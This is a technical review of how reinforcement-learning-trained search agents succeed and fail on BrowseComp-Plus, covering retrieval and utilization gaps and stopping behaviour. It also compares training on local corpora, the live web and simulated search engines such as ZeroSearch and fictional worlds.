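If $u=0.2$ and $f=0.3$, five failed searches raise this probability from 20% to about 60%. With a search tool twice as reliable, two failures have about the same effect, which fits the explanation in *Rethinking Agentic RAG*. If $u=0$, the probability stays at zero however many searches fail. An agent trained only on answerable questions has no reason to treat failure as a sign that the answer is missing, so it will keep searching, or guess, when a user asks about something nobody has published.

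## Labelled trajectories: does more searching find more evidence?

After five failed searches, an agent may be one query away from the document it needs or looking in the wrong place. Labelled documents help distinguish these cases by showing after every search whether the agent has found anything relevant. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu, Mao and Chua, 2026) used such labels to follow six open-weight agents through hundreds of hard questions. The agents that searched more did not answer better, but their extra searches were not necessarily useless.

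### Six agents, one search engine

The agents attempted all 830 questions in BrowseComp-Plus, which comes with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Human annotators marked an average of 6.1 documents per question as *evidence*, meaning relevant to the question, and 2.9 of those as gold documents. Every agent used the same search engine, which returned five results per query with an excerpt from each. The agents could also open a document in full. Each attempt could last at most 128 turns and 150 minutes, and GPT-4o judged the answers.

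| Agent | Correct | Gold documents found | Ended without an answer | Searches, median (mean) | Queries per search turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 52.0% | 12.8% | 33 (32) | 1.00 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 64.2% | 38.0% | 30 (28) | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2% | 63.0% | 1.3% | 19 (22) | 1.74 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 75.4% | 0.7% | 21 (29) | 1.49 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 78.2% | 16.5% | 22 (27) | 1.01 |
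| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 78.7% | 9.8% | 14 (20) | 1.87 |

GLM 5.1 had the highest accuracy and made the fewest searches, while gpt-oss-120b had the lowest accuracy and made the most. Accuracy correlated strongly with the share of evidence documents an agent had found by its 25th search (0.99), but barely with how much text it had accumulated by the end (0.16). These correlations describe only six agents, which differ in size and many other ways, so they don't show what caused the differences in accuracy.

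*BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), the benchmark's own paper, entered each question word for word into the same retrieval model, and the top 100 results contained 55.8% of the gold documents. GLM 5.1 averaged 20 searches, or at most 100 results, and found 78.7%, so its queries were much better than the original question. But gpt-oss-120b averaged 32 searches, or up to 160 results, and found only 52.0%. It might have found as many by searching once with the original question and reading further down the results.

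### One trajectory, search by search

If $D_k$ is again the set of relevant documents found after $k$ searches, and $E$ is the set of all evidence documents for the question, *cumulative recall* is

$$\frac{|D_k|}{|E|}$$

Suppose a question has four evidence documents, A, B, C and D, of which C and D are gold. An agent makes five searches:

| Search | Evidence in the results | Found so far | Cumulative recall |
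|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 25% |
| 2 | none | A | 25% |
| 3 | A, C | A, C | 50% |
| 4 | C | A, C | 50% |
| 5 | none | A, C | 50% |

Only the first and third searches added evidence. If the agent now gives a wrong answer, the failure is a *utilization gap*, because the agent had already found C, a gold document. If it had given the wrong answer after the second search, the failure would be a *retrieval gap*, because A is evidence but not gold. Liu and Zhu apply the same two labels to attempts that end without an answer.

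Retrieval gaps made up 51.6% to 64.1% of failures for five of the six agents and 48.0% for the sixth, Kimi K2.6. In most retrieval gaps, the agent had found no evidence documents, let alone a gold one, so it was probably pursuing the wrong idea. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were almost equally accurate, but Kimi failed more often with a gold document in its results, while DeepSeek failed more often without one.

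The two gaps are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. A gold document must count as found once it appears in the search results, because Kimi K2.6 opened only 1.2 documents per question but "found" more than two gold ones. The agent may therefore have seen only an excerpt that lacks the decisive sentence. It can also have the right sentence without knowing that it concerns the right person. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026) describes a question about a woman's mother in which the gold document gives the mother's age, while other documents help to establish whose family is meant. The same paper also found gold documents that do not contain the answer. A wrong answer in any of these cases counts as a utilization gap, even though the agent never had everything it needed.

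Low recall can also understate how well an agent has searched. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) reports that each answer in BrowseComp-Plus typically appears in two documents, and sometimes in as many as ten, any one of which is enough. An agent that finds half the gold documents may therefore not need the rest.

Liu and Zhu gave GPT-4o the gold documents directly to test how well it would answer with perfect retrieval. It answered 87.4% of the questions correctly, so it missed about one in eight despite having the evidence. They also suggest that some agents could correct nearly a fifth of their wrong answers by fixing the format. That seems optimistic, because they counted a wrong answer as a formatting error if its string similarity to the correct answer was at least 0.6. By a standard character comparison, "1986" and "1987" score 0.75, so a wrong year could count as a formatting error.

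### Most searches add nothing new

Liu and Zhu divide each trajectory into *episodes*, each made up of one search and any documents the agent opens before the next search. Depending on the agent, 77.5% to 93.6% of episodes added no new evidence. Most of these found nothing relevant, and the rest found only evidence the agent already had.

These percentages partly reflect the small number of labelled documents. An episode counts as productive only if it finds a new one, and the average question has about six. gpt-oss-120b made 32 searches per question, so at most about 19% of its episodes could be productive, even if it found every labelled document. For GLM 5.1, which made 20, the maximum is about 30%. Ruling out a wrong candidate doesn't count as productive either, nor does a cross-check that returns to a document already found.

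The agents found most of their evidence early. By the fifth episode, GLM 5.1 had a gold document on 51.9% of questions and Tongyi DeepResearch on 28.8%. By the 25th, every agent was within 4 to 10 points of its final figure. Liu and Zhu conclude that evidence arrives early or not at all. However, many attempts had ended by then, so gains would slow even if later searches were as good as earlier ones. The success rate of the next search among attempts still running would be a better test.

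Liu and Zhu also estimate that stopping every attempt after 20 episodes would keep 86.3% to 92.4% of each agent's accuracy. They count a correct answer as kept if the agent had found its first gold document by then, or answered correctly without ever finding one. This is an upper bound, as they acknowledge, because an agent stopped at that point might not have given the answer it eventually reached. Even by this estimate, the limit would lose between one in thirteen and one in seven correct answers, all from attempts that found their first gold document later. With a limit of 40 episodes, the estimate rises to between 97.0% and 99.8%.

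*When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (2026) measured the effect of stopping more directly, with Search-R1 on 200 questions. After each search, a fixed probe produced an answer from the evidence so far. The agent made 143 of its 523 searches (27.3%) when the probe's answer was already correct. These extra searches did no harm on 60 questions, but on ten the agent ended with a wrong answer after the probe had given a correct one.

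| Searches before answering | Exact match |
|---|---|
| 0 | 18.5% |
| 1 | 34.0% |
| 2 | 43.0% |
| 3 | 46.0% |
| 4 | 47.0% |
| Agent decides | 46.5% |
| Best stopping point for each question | 51.5% |

Nobody could use the last rule in practice, since it requires knowing the answer. But the table shows why a single limit is a poor substitute for good judgment. Stopping every trajectory after two searches loses 3.5 points, even though many questions needed no more than two.

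Agents also often stop too soon. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a finding from another benchmark, SeekBench, that search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before gathering sufficient evidence in 76.5% of trajectories. This is compatible with the earlier result, which concerns correct answers rather than evidence. An agent that guesses correctly after one search is scored as correct, even though it hasn't gathered enough evidence to show a reader why the answer is right.

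### Why failed attempts are longer

Wrong trajectories in Liu and Zhu's study were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as correct ones. A simple model produces the same pattern without assuming that long searches cause errors, so the difference in length does not show that they do.

Suppose every search has a 5% chance of finding the decisive document. The agent answers correctly as soon as it finds it, and gives up after 30 searches. It then succeeds with probability

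$$1-0.95^{30}\approx0.79$$

Successful attempts take 11.8 searches on average. Failed ones always take 30, about 2.5 times as many, because an attempt continues until it succeeds or reaches the 30-search limit. Later searches are just as likely to succeed as earlier ones, and cutting the limit to 10 would reduce the success rate from 79% to 40%.

Under the same model, stopping early at a limit of 20 would keep 82% of the successes, not far below the 86% to 92% that Liu and Zhu estimate for real agents. Their estimate is therefore only mild evidence that the agents' later searches were worth less.

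According to the labels, between 48% and 64% of failed attempts never found a gold document. The last new piece of evidence in failed attempts arrived only 0.6 to 6.7 episodes later than in correct ones, so most of their additional length came after that discovery. Liu and Zhu call this a "wasted tail" but also describe it as rational, because the agent is still searching for an answer it doesn't have. Stopping earlier would save time and money on these questions, but the agent would need different queries to improve its answers.

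### Repeats, changes of direction and parallel queries

To see which queries work, Liu and Zhu compared the words in each query with those in the previous one. A *repeat* shares at least 85% of its words with the previous query, and a *pivot*, or change of direction, shares less than 25%.

gpt-oss-120b repeated itself on 5.0% of moves, and the other agents on 1.5% or less once Liu and Zhu had set aside searches by Tongyi DeepResearch that the program rejected as malformed. Across the six agents, more repetition went with lower accuracy. It also went with a lower chance of finding gold documents on the same question, but this link lost its statistical significance when the analysis allowed for fixed differences between agents. Much of the pattern may therefore come from one weak agent that happens to repeat itself.

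The count also includes only near copies. "Alder Hall architect" and "who designed Alder Hall" share two of five distinct words, or 40%, so the pair counts as neither a repeat nor a pivot, although the two queries mean the same thing. This is one reason these rates are so far below the 32% that Ning and colleagues found when they labelled queries by meaning.

Changes of direction were unrelated to success. They made up 70.1% of moves for Kimi K2.6 and 47.5% for GLM 5.1, the two most accurate agents. One question described a US state through clues such as its population growth and the height of its capitol. Kimi tested one state after another against the clues until it reached Idaho and the correct answer, the mountain bluebird. GLM misread a clue about a neighboring country, settled on Uttarakhand in India and explained away everything that didn't fit. On another question, GLM identified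 the author of an article within 19 turns, while Kimi spent 90 turns changing direction without identifying the author. GLM was right and Kimi wrong on 109 questions, and the reverse was true on 68.

Sending several queries in one turn was more consistently associated with success. Accuracy was 2 to 4 points higher for each standard deviation increase in queries per turn, after controlling for differences between agents and in recall. Trying several angles at once might keep an agent from committing to its first interpretation. But the agents chose when to do this, and may have done so on questions they already understood well enough to split into parts. Kimi K2.6 got 69.2% of its answers right while sending almost all its queries one at a time.

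### Different agents on the same question

Differences between agents' averages reflect both the quality of their searches and everything else that makes one model better than another, so Liu and Zhu compared agents on the same question. On the 366 questions where only some agents found a gold document, those that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%.

So agents almost never answered these questions correctly without retrieving a gold document. Controlling for recall removed 56% to 60% of each stronger agent's advantage over gpt-oss-120b, leaving 40% to 44% for other abilities, such as reading the evidence correctly.

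It's harder to say why the successful agents found the documents. A model that already suspects the answer can search for it by name, and the gold document will probably appear. Liu and Zhu recognize that their test can't separate skill at writing queries from the use of prior knowledge. The 2.2% figure can't separate them either, because an agent that remembered the answer and then confirmed it would count as a successful searcher.

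The comparison also doesn't settle whether long searches do harm. Where agents disagreed on the same question, the correct ones made 14 fewer searches on average. But agents tend to stop when they find what they need, and comparing them on the same question controls for difficulty, not for this tendency. In the model with a 5% chance per search, every question is equally hard, and an agent that succeeds still searches less than one that fails.

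### A smaller test on the open web

Liu and Zhu repeated the analysis on 200 BrowseComp questions with a live commercial search service. Four of the agents completed the test within its budget. The open web has no human relevance labels, so a language model listed the facts each question required, marked which steps uncovered a new one, and judged whether the agent had gathered enough to answer.

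GLM 5.1 was again the most accurate, at 64.0%, and made the fewest tool calls, about 65 per question. DeepSeek V4 Pro made the most calls, 81 per question, and scored 61.5%. Tongyi DeepResearch scored 42.5% and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 30.5%. Accuracy correlated at 0.99 with the share of questions judged to have sufficient evidence and at 0.12 with the number of calls. Retrieval gaps accounted for 68% to 88% of errors.

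This agreement supports the main study less than the correlation suggests, because there are only four agents and the judge's labels may not be independent of the answers. The judge model may be more likely to call the evidence sufficient when a trajectory ends in a confident, correct answer. Human labels attached to documents before any agent searches avoid this problem.

### What training changed

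All six agents were finished products with different training histories, so Liu and Zhu's results show how good and bad searches differ, but they can't show whether reinforcement learning made any of these agents search better. To find that out, researchers would need to apply the same labels to *checkpoints*, versions of one agent saved during training.

Suppose an agent answers 20 of 100 questions correctly before training, with 60 retrieval gaps and 20 utilization gaps, and answers 40 correctly afterwards. If retrieval gaps have fallen to 40, the agent has learned to find more evidence. If there are still 60 and the utilization gaps have disappeared, it finds no more than before but makes better use of what it finds. The score is the same in both cases, and the number of searches might be too. Comparing checkpoints would also show whether the unproductive tail grows during training or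 was there from the start.

No 2026 study appears to have done this in full for an agent trained on a plain outcome reward. The closest is the SARL study by Lee and colleagues, in which distinct queries and document recall both rose. With AutoRefine and ReSeek, two competing methods that start from the same 7B model, distinct queries declined and recall stayed flat, so reinforcement learning on search doesn't always increase either. But the comparison leaves out Search-R1, the plain outcome-reward agent, and doesn't divide failures into the two gaps. On BrowseComp-Plus, where SARL used a specially prepared Wikipedia collection, its recall improved modestly and its accuracy reached only 10.3%.

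Other studies offer narrower evidence. *BRIDGE* (2026) follows one question across checkpoints, about which company's advertisements feature an actor from *The Walking Dead*. At training step 50, the agent entered the whole question as a single query, found the episode and answered wrongly. After further training, it added a second search about the actor and found the missing evidence. The example shows a search habit developing, but doesn't show how often this happens. *T-Search* (2026) tracks recall over about 70 training steps, but its reward measures recall, so an increase wouldn't show what agents learn from an outcome reward.

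*Can David Beat Goliath?* (2026) compares rewards for training a 1.5B model. With only an outcome reward, the agent found all the necessary documents on 18.5% of HotpotQA questions. Adding a reward for covering the evidence raised this to 27.4%, so the outcome reward alone left considerable room for better retrieval, at least in a model this small.

Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of trained and untrained searching in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*. They trained Qwen3-8B with four methods and tested it on 2,000 questions with labelled supporting documents. At each search, they gave the trained agent's history to the untrained model and asked it for the next query. They then compared how many supporting documents this query and the trained agent's own query found, and how much each query's results overlapped with those of earlier searches.

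| Method | What gets credit | Recall per search, untrained → trained | Overlap, untrained → trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | the final answer only | 41.73% → 37.23% | 7.87% → 4.20% |
| GiGPO | also actions that do better than others in similar situations | 40.00% → 49.58% | 7.64% → 10.48% |
| IGPO | also searches that make the right answer more probable | 43.62% → 43.09% | 36.02% → 40.15% |
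| Tree-GRPO | the final answer, compared across branches of a trajectory | 42.55% → 39.76% | 8.66% → 26.51% |

Under a plain outcome reward, the trained agent's individual queries found fewer supporting documents than the untrained model's, but they also returned fewer documents the agent had already seen. Zhao and colleagues infer that trained search agents "are not necessarily better query writers". Part of the difference may come from the test, which explicitly asked the untrained model for a query and gave it the trained agent's history.

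An agent with lower recall per search can also find as much evidence overall, or more. If a question needs two documents and each of two queries returns one of them, recall is 50% per search, but total recall is 50% if both queries return the same document and 100% if they return different ones. Search-R1's lower overlap could therefore make up for its weaker individual queries. Comparing cumulative recall for the trained and untrained models, with each running its own searches from the beginning, would show whether it does.

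## Training on local corpora, the live web and simulated search engines

An agent's *training environment* is the source of its search results during training. Many projects use a fixed collection of documents, some pay to search the live web, and others have a language model write the results. Whether an outcome reward encourages searching depends partly on what the searches return, so the same model, questions and reward can lead to different habits in different environments.

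| Environment | What returns results | Main cost | Same results for a repeated query? | Typical noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local corpus | a retrieval program and stored documents | hardware for the index | yes | passages on the wrong topic |
| Live web | a commercial search engine and websites | a fee per query | only if saved | blocked pages, outdated or irrelevant text |
| Simulated engine | a language model | processors to run the model | not necessarily | invented facts, off-topic text |

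### What each environment costs

Search-R1's corpus is a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Once the index is running, extra queries cost very little, and other teams can repeat the experiment with the same documents. But the agent never retrieves a fact that Wikipedia lacked in 2018 or encounters a page that fails to load.

A local corpus can also imitate the web more closely. *REDSearcher* (2026) describes one with tens of millions of documents, drawn from Wikipedia and saved results of earlier web searches. The corpus deliberately includes distracting material, and its search tool works like the live one. The developers built it for early experiments because live search services were expensive and unstable, and tools for fetching web pages often failed.

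*ZeroSearch* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a training run with about 64,000 queries would cost $586.70 in fees for Google results, compared with $17.70 to $70.80 for processors to run a simulated engine. The run has 200 steps, each with five attempts at 64 questions, so the estimate allows about one query per attempt. At the same Google price per query, DeepResearcher's first 139,000 attempts would cost about $3,800 if each sent three queries, before any savings from reusing results. *SearchGym* (2026) calls the cost of live search prohibitive for large-scale training, which may be true for a university group but less so for a large company.

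### Thousands of live searches at once

DeepResearcher makes 4,096 attempts per training step. These can create many searches and page requests at once (the paper gives 4,096 as an example), and DeepResearcher spreads the work over 50 servers. Providers may also limit the rate of requests. At 200 per second, for example, 4,096 searches take at least 20 seconds. Some websites block automated visitors or send them irrelevant text, so the program retries failed requests.

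The program also saves search results and reuses them if the agent sends an identical query within a set period, such as seven days. This saves money and makes live web searches more repeatable. It also makes GRPO's comparisons fairer, because two attempts that send the same query get the same results, so a difference in their rewards can't come from a change in the search engine.

Each search returns a fixed number of results, such as ten, each with a title, URL and excerpt. If the agent asks to open a page, a separate reading agent splits the page into segments and reads them in order. It notes anything relevant, decides after each segment whether to continue, and returns only its notes. It may skip the rest of the page if the first segments look irrelevant. The agent in training therefore sees less of the web's clutter than the term "live web" suggests. It may also miss an answer near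 the bottom of a long page, and it can't detect that the reading agent stopped too early.

### One model, four search engines

Jin and colleagues ran the cleanest test of the training environment, changing only the search engine. In each run, they trained the raw Qwen2.5-7B model with PPO on the same questions and Wikipedia corpus, and the engine returned three passages.

One engine returned passages at random. Another, BM25, ranked passages by the words they shared with the query, giving more weight to rare words. The other two used *dense retrieval*, in which a model called E5 turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Exact search finds the passages whose lists best match the query's, while approximate search is faster but can miss some of them.

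| Engine | Retrieval recall | Exact match, seven-set average | Search calls during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 0% | 24.1% | soon almost none |
| BM25 | 17.6% | 35.2% | gradual increase |
| Dense, approximate | 26.1% | 37.9% | moderate number |
| Dense, exact | 30.4% | 43.0% | moderate number |

A simple model helps to explain the search calls. Suppose a question depends on one passage, and each query finds it with probability $f$, independently of the others. The probability that query $k$ is the one that finds it is

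$$f(1-f)^{k-1}$$

| Chance per query | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

With a weak search engine, the first query is less likely to find the passage the agent needs, so a third query is more useful. Attempts with extra queries then succeed more often than shorter ones, and training reinforces them. This fits the rise in queries under BM25. With a strong engine, the agent usually has what it needs after one or two queries. Further queries seldom change the reward, so training does little to encourage them.

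The quick fall in the number of searches suggests that searches returning random passages did some harm. If they had only been useless, the number would have drifted. Irrelevant passages can distract the model, and every search is another chance to make a formatting error or run out of turns before answering. Searching then succeeds less often than answering from memory, so training discourages it.

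Under the model, every new query has a fresh chance of success, which isn't always true. Jin and colleagues include a question about which member of the Hells Angels stabbed a man at a rock concert in 1969. The agent trained with BM25 learned from its first search that the concert was Altamont, and added the name to its second query. Its third query differed from the second only in the word "individual" and returned the same passage, about fossils named after the Rolling Stones. The agent then answered wrongly. Only the second query was much of a refinement, although Jin and colleagues describe the extra queries under BM25 as refined.

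The agent trained with dense retrieval, either exact or approximate (the example is labelled only "E5", which could mean either), entered almost the whole question as its query. It found an article about the victim's death and answered correctly after one search. Such a query suits an engine that matches text by meaning, so the engine may influence how an agent words its queries as well as how many it sends. The agent trained with random passages didn't search at all, placed the events at Woodstock and answered "Manson".

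In another example, the BM25 agent searched three times and then wrote "Fail to answer", although abstaining earned no reward. The E5 agent searched twice and answered correctly, but the useful clue was in its first results.

The accuracy figures are harder to interpret than the search calls. Each agent was tested with the engine it had trained on, so an agent with a better engine would score higher even if it had learned nothing different. Changing the engine after training separates the effect of training from the effect of the engine used in testing. The agents may also have had different amounts of training, because Jin and colleagues stopped a run if its reward collapsed and used the last version before the collapse. Runs with weaker engines were less stable. The 24.1% accuracy with random passages mostly reflects what the model remembered.

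How the engines rank also depends on the questions. Although weaker on average, BM25 beat approximate dense retrieval on HotpotQA (40.4% to 37.2%) and 2WikiMultiHopQA (37.0% to 28.7%), with higher recall on both.

### Does an agent need to train on the live web?

Zheng and colleagues call training on the live web "a fundamental requirement" for robust research agents. They base this claim on comparisons with Search-R1 and R1-Searcher, both trained on a local copy of Wikipedia. Each cell in the table below gives F1 and then the share of answers that a model judge marked correct.

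| Set | Search-R1, from the raw model | R1-Searcher | DeepResearcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 45.4 / 60.0 | 35.4 / 52.3 | 39.6 / 61.9 |
| HotpotQA | 55.9 / 63.0 | 44.8 / 53.1 | 52.8 / 64.3 |
| PopQA | 43.2 / 47.0 | 42.7 / 43.4 | 48.5 / 52.7 |
| Bamboogle | 56.5 / 57.6 | 64.8 / 65.6 | 71.0 / 72.8 |

The main example is Bamboogle, where DeepResearcher answered 72.8% of the 125 questions correctly (91) and R1-Searcher 65.6% (82), even though both could search the web. If the scores came from separate samples of questions, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about −4 to +19 percentage points. Both agents answered the same questions, so a paired comparison could be more precise. On NQ and HotpotQA, Search-R1 had a higher F1 than DeepResearcher, while DeepResearcher led by less than two points in the judge's scores.

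PopQA is better evidence that DeepResearcher is the stronger system. Its lead over R1-Searcher there is 9.3 points on 512 questions, or about 48 answers, which is unlikely to be chance. But the two systems differ in much more than where they trained:

- R1-Searcher's web search covered only English Wikipedia and automatically summarized the first three pages. DeepResearcher could search any site and choose which pages to open.
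- DeepResearcher's 80,000 training questions left out those that its base model could already answer, and three quarters of them required several steps.
- DeepResearcher had a separate agent to read pages for it.

The restriction to Wikipedia is a particular problem for the argument. Zheng and colleagues attribute the Bamboogle result to the questions needing knowledge from outside Wikipedia. If they are right, R1-Searcher was at a disadvantage during the test, regardless of how it was trained. However, *SSRL* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists Wikipedia as Bamboogle's source. If that is correct, Zheng and colleagues' explanation is doubtful.

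Web access can also raise scores without any training. Zheng and colleagues tested Search-o1, which relies on prompting alone, with a local corpus and with the web. On Bamboogle, it scored 38.4% with the corpus and 53.6% with the web. This difference of 19 questions is twice DeepResearcher's lead over R1-Searcher. On PopQA, web access raised Search-o1's score by only one point, so it doesn't explain all the differences in score.

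These comparisons show that DeepResearcher is a good agent, but they don't show whether it had to train on the live web to become one. To test that, researchers would need to train the same model twice with the same questions and tools, once on the live web and once on a local corpus, and then test both versions on the live web.

### A language model that plays the search engine

ZeroSearch is evidence that training search agents doesn't strictly require a search engine. During training, a second language model writes the documents that a search engine would otherwise return.

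To build this simulator, Sun and colleagues had a model answer questions with a real search engine and collected its queries and results. A model judge labelled each document *useful* if it contained enough information to answer the query and *noisy* if it didn't. They then trained a Qwen2.5 model to write both kinds in the style of real search results. For each query, the simulator writes five documents of about 30 words each, and one word in its prompt determines whether they should be useful or noisy.

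The simulator's prompt also includes the agent's original question and the correct answer. This lets a fairly small model write useful documents even for questions it couldn't answer itself. It may also make searching too easy. A real engine can return the answer only if the query leads to a page containing it, but the simulator could supply the answer in response to a poor query. The agent would then get a reward for a query that would fail on Google.

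Sun and colleagues make the results worse as training goes on. At step $i$ of $m$, the probability of noisy documents is

$$p_i=p_s+\frac{4^{i/m}-1}{3}(p_e-p_s)$$

where $p_s$ is the starting probability and $p_e$ the final one. For the 7B agents, it rises from 0 to 0.75. Halfway through training, the fraction is (2 − 1)/3, or one third, so the agent gets noisy documents 25% of the time. Most of the increase comes in the second half, after the agent has had time to learn the search format.

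Sun and colleagues compared this schedule with a constant noise level of 50%. The raw 3B Qwen agent averaged 34.5% with the schedule and 32.6% with constant noise, and a Llama agent of the same size averaged 36.1% and 34.8%. They credit the gradual increase in difficulty. However, the 3B Qwen agent's noise rose only from 0 to 25%, averaging about 10% over the whole run, so it may have done better simply because it had far less noise.

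The table shows the average exact-match score across seven question sets for the 3B Qwen base model after training with different search engines. All the agents could search Google at test time.

| Engine during training | Exact match |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 8.8% |
| 3B simulator, prompted only | 29.4% |
| 14B simulator, prompted only | 31.5% |
| 3B simulator, trained | 30.5% |
| 7B simulator, trained | 33.5% |
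| 14B simulator, trained | 34.5% |
| Google | 32.8% |

Training with even the worst simulator gave most of the improvement that training with Google did. The trained 14B simulator gave better results than Google for all six models that Sun and colleagues tried, by between 0.5 and 3.6 points. Most of these gaps are small enough to be chance, but it would be odd for the simulator to come out ahead all six times if Google were clearly better. The results suggest that an agent of this size can use invented documents to learn the basic routine of searching, reading and answering, at least for short factual questions.

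Sun and colleagues plot the number of turns taken by one Llama agent trained with a simulated search engine. The number dropped sharply at first, then rose with the reward and leveled off. They attribute the drop to the agent learning how to call the search engine and cutting redundant turns. They don't plot the same curve for an agent trained on Google, so we can't tell whether the simulator changed how much the agent searched. They do compare rewards during training, which were smoother and eventually higher with the simulator than with Google, but those rewards also depend on how easy the simulator made the questions.

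### An agent that writes its own results

Fan and colleagues removed the second model as well. In their method, the agent writes a query, writes the search results from its own memory, and continues reasoning until it answers. The reward depends on the answer and the format. The number of "searches" fell early in training as the models adapted to the format. Fan and colleagues report that the 8B Llama model learned later in training to split questions into parts and reflect on its progress. Because these searches bring in no new information, counting them measures only how the model organizes its recall.

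They then replaced the self-written results with real ones. The table gives average exact match on six question sets.

| Model | Self-written results | Up to three replaced | All replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35.2% | 41.9% | 41.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.1% | 35.5% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.0% | 32.8% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.2% | 47.9% | 46.8% |

Three of the four models could use real documents that they had never seen in training, and the 7B Qwen model gained almost 18 points, but the 8B Llama model got worse. An untrained version of the Llama model scored 39.2% when given Google results along with the question, so self-search training had barely improved its use of real results. Fan and colleagues suggest that real results differed too much from the ones it had learned to write. It could also lose the most, because it already answered more questions from memory than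 the others did. During training, its search results had contained only what it could already produce itself, so it had no practice in deciding when to trust a source over its memory.

### Fictional worlds and the habit of opening pages

A simulator that imitates the real web may invent plausible facts that the agent later treats as true. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from the team behind the Qwen models, avoids this by using entirely fictional worlds. Each of its 1,000 environments starts from a database of 300 to 500 rows of fictional facts, such as a 2029 sales ranking of invented phones. A language model writes search results and web pages that agree with the database. The agent can't answer from memory because the answers exist only in that environment.

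The simulator was also instructed to "tease information without fully answering" in the search excerpts, so the agent had to open pages to get the rest. The Qwen team compared this with training on a live search engine, using the same 35-billion-parameter starting model for both. They tested the resulting agents on WideSearch, a set of 200 tasks that involve filling in tables with information from the real web.

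| | Before training | Fictional worlds | Live search engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches per trajectory | about 5 | about 3.5 | about 3.5 |
| Pages opened per trajectory | about 2.5 | about 4.0 | about 1.5 |
| F1 for table cells | 34.0% | 50.3% | 45.6% |

This is the clearest evidence that a simulator can change an agent's habits. Both agents learned to search less, so a log of search calls alone would not have distinguished them. But the agent trained in the fictional worlds came to open more pages, while the one trained on the live engine came to open fewer. The excerpts in the search results are probably the reason. If the live engine's excerpts often contained the answer, opening a page wasted a turn, whereas in the fictional worlds the agent had to open pages to finish the task.

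The higher score doesn't show that simulated search is better in general. The live engine couldn't answer questions about fictional worlds, so the two agents presumably trained on different questions, and the curves cover only the first 60 steps. A much larger model, with 397 billion parameters, also improved in the fictional worlds, from 70.1% to 74.0%, so the method isn't limited to small agents. *Qwen-AgentWorld* also says the training taught agents to cross-reference sources, but data on calls and F1 scores can't establish that.

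### What simulated results leave out

Search is hard to simulate well. When the Qwen team tested how well language models imitate seven kinds of environment, the best score for search was 37.8 out of 100, compared with 68.5 for software engineering. Even a convincing simulator can leave out situations an agent will meet on the web.

ZeroSearch doesn't expose the agent to searches that fail because the information doesn't exist, since its simulator always writes five documents and every training question has an answer. Noisy documents give the agent practice with failed searches, but these failures come from a random draw, not from the wording of the query. If the program makes a new draw for each call, an agent that repeats a failed query word for word may get useful documents the second time. In a local corpus, the same query would fail again. Training with the simulator could therefore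 reward duplicate queries that are useless with a real engine.

Conflicting sources are also rare by design. ZeroSearch's prompts request either five useful documents or five noisy ones, and the fictional worlds are meant to be consistent. *DeepStress* (2026), which tests search agents with simulated documents, has a similar limitation. It returns one document per call, so the agent never has to choose between conflicting documents in the same set of results. The paper adds that model-written documents may be cleaner and less varied than real ones.

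The simulator's own errors are harder still for an agent to learn from. When asked for useful documents about who came second in the 2018 Tour de France, ZeroSearch's simulator correctly named Tom Dumoulin but put Geraint Thomas, the winner, third. The reward depends only on the final answer, so the agent isn't penalized for believing the document's other claims. It also can't check them against an independent source, because the same model writes every document. An agent could learn to send a checking query in such an environment, but not to tell whether two sources are independent.

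Some of these gaps come from how researchers have built simulators so far. A designer could set up a simulator to return nothing for some queries or to generate pages that contradict each other. The designer would also know which page was correct, which is often unclear on the live web.

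## Experiments on the base model and earlier tool-use training

Two models trained in the same environment, on the same questions and for the same reward, can learn to search very differently. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does some of the time, and models differ in what they do at the start. Some almost never write a valid search call, while others have had a *cold start* (supervised training on example trajectories) and begin with long searches copied from a stronger model.

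### Why rare habits grow slowly

Suppose a model searches in a share $q$ of its attempts and answers from memory in the rest, with success rates $p_s$ and $p_m$. Its average reward is $qp_s+(1-q)p_m$. Training doesn't adjust $q$ directly. It adjusts an underlying score $\theta$, with $q=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and the average reward changes with $\theta$ at the rate

$$q(1-q)(p_s-p_m)$$

If $q$ is zero, the push towards searching is zero, however useful searching would be. At $q=0.01$ the push is 0.0099 times the gap in success rates, and at $q=0.5$ it is 0.25 times the gap, about 25 times as strong. A useful but rare habit should therefore spread slowly at first and then speed up. GRPO's scaling changes the size of the push but doesn't remove the problem, because with groups of five attempts and $q=0.01$, only about 5% of groups contain a search.

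$q$ can be low because the model rarely tries to search or because it rarely writes the call correctly. If it tries to search in a share $a$ of attempts and writes the call correctly in a share $v$ of those, then $q=av$. A model that tries 90% of the time and gets the format right 2% of the time has the same $q$, 1.8%, as one that tries 2% of the time and gets it right 90% of the time. The first needs help with the format and the second needs an incentive to search, but a log of valid calls can't distinguish them.

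### A reasoning model that hardly searched

This ambiguity affects an experiment in which Jin and colleagues gave the same training to general models and to models specialized for reasoning. The reasoning models were Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. The table gives average exact match on the usual seven question sets.

| Starting model | PPO | GRPO |
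|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, raw | 43.4% | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 34.4% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, raw | 45.9% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 43.2% | 32.1% |

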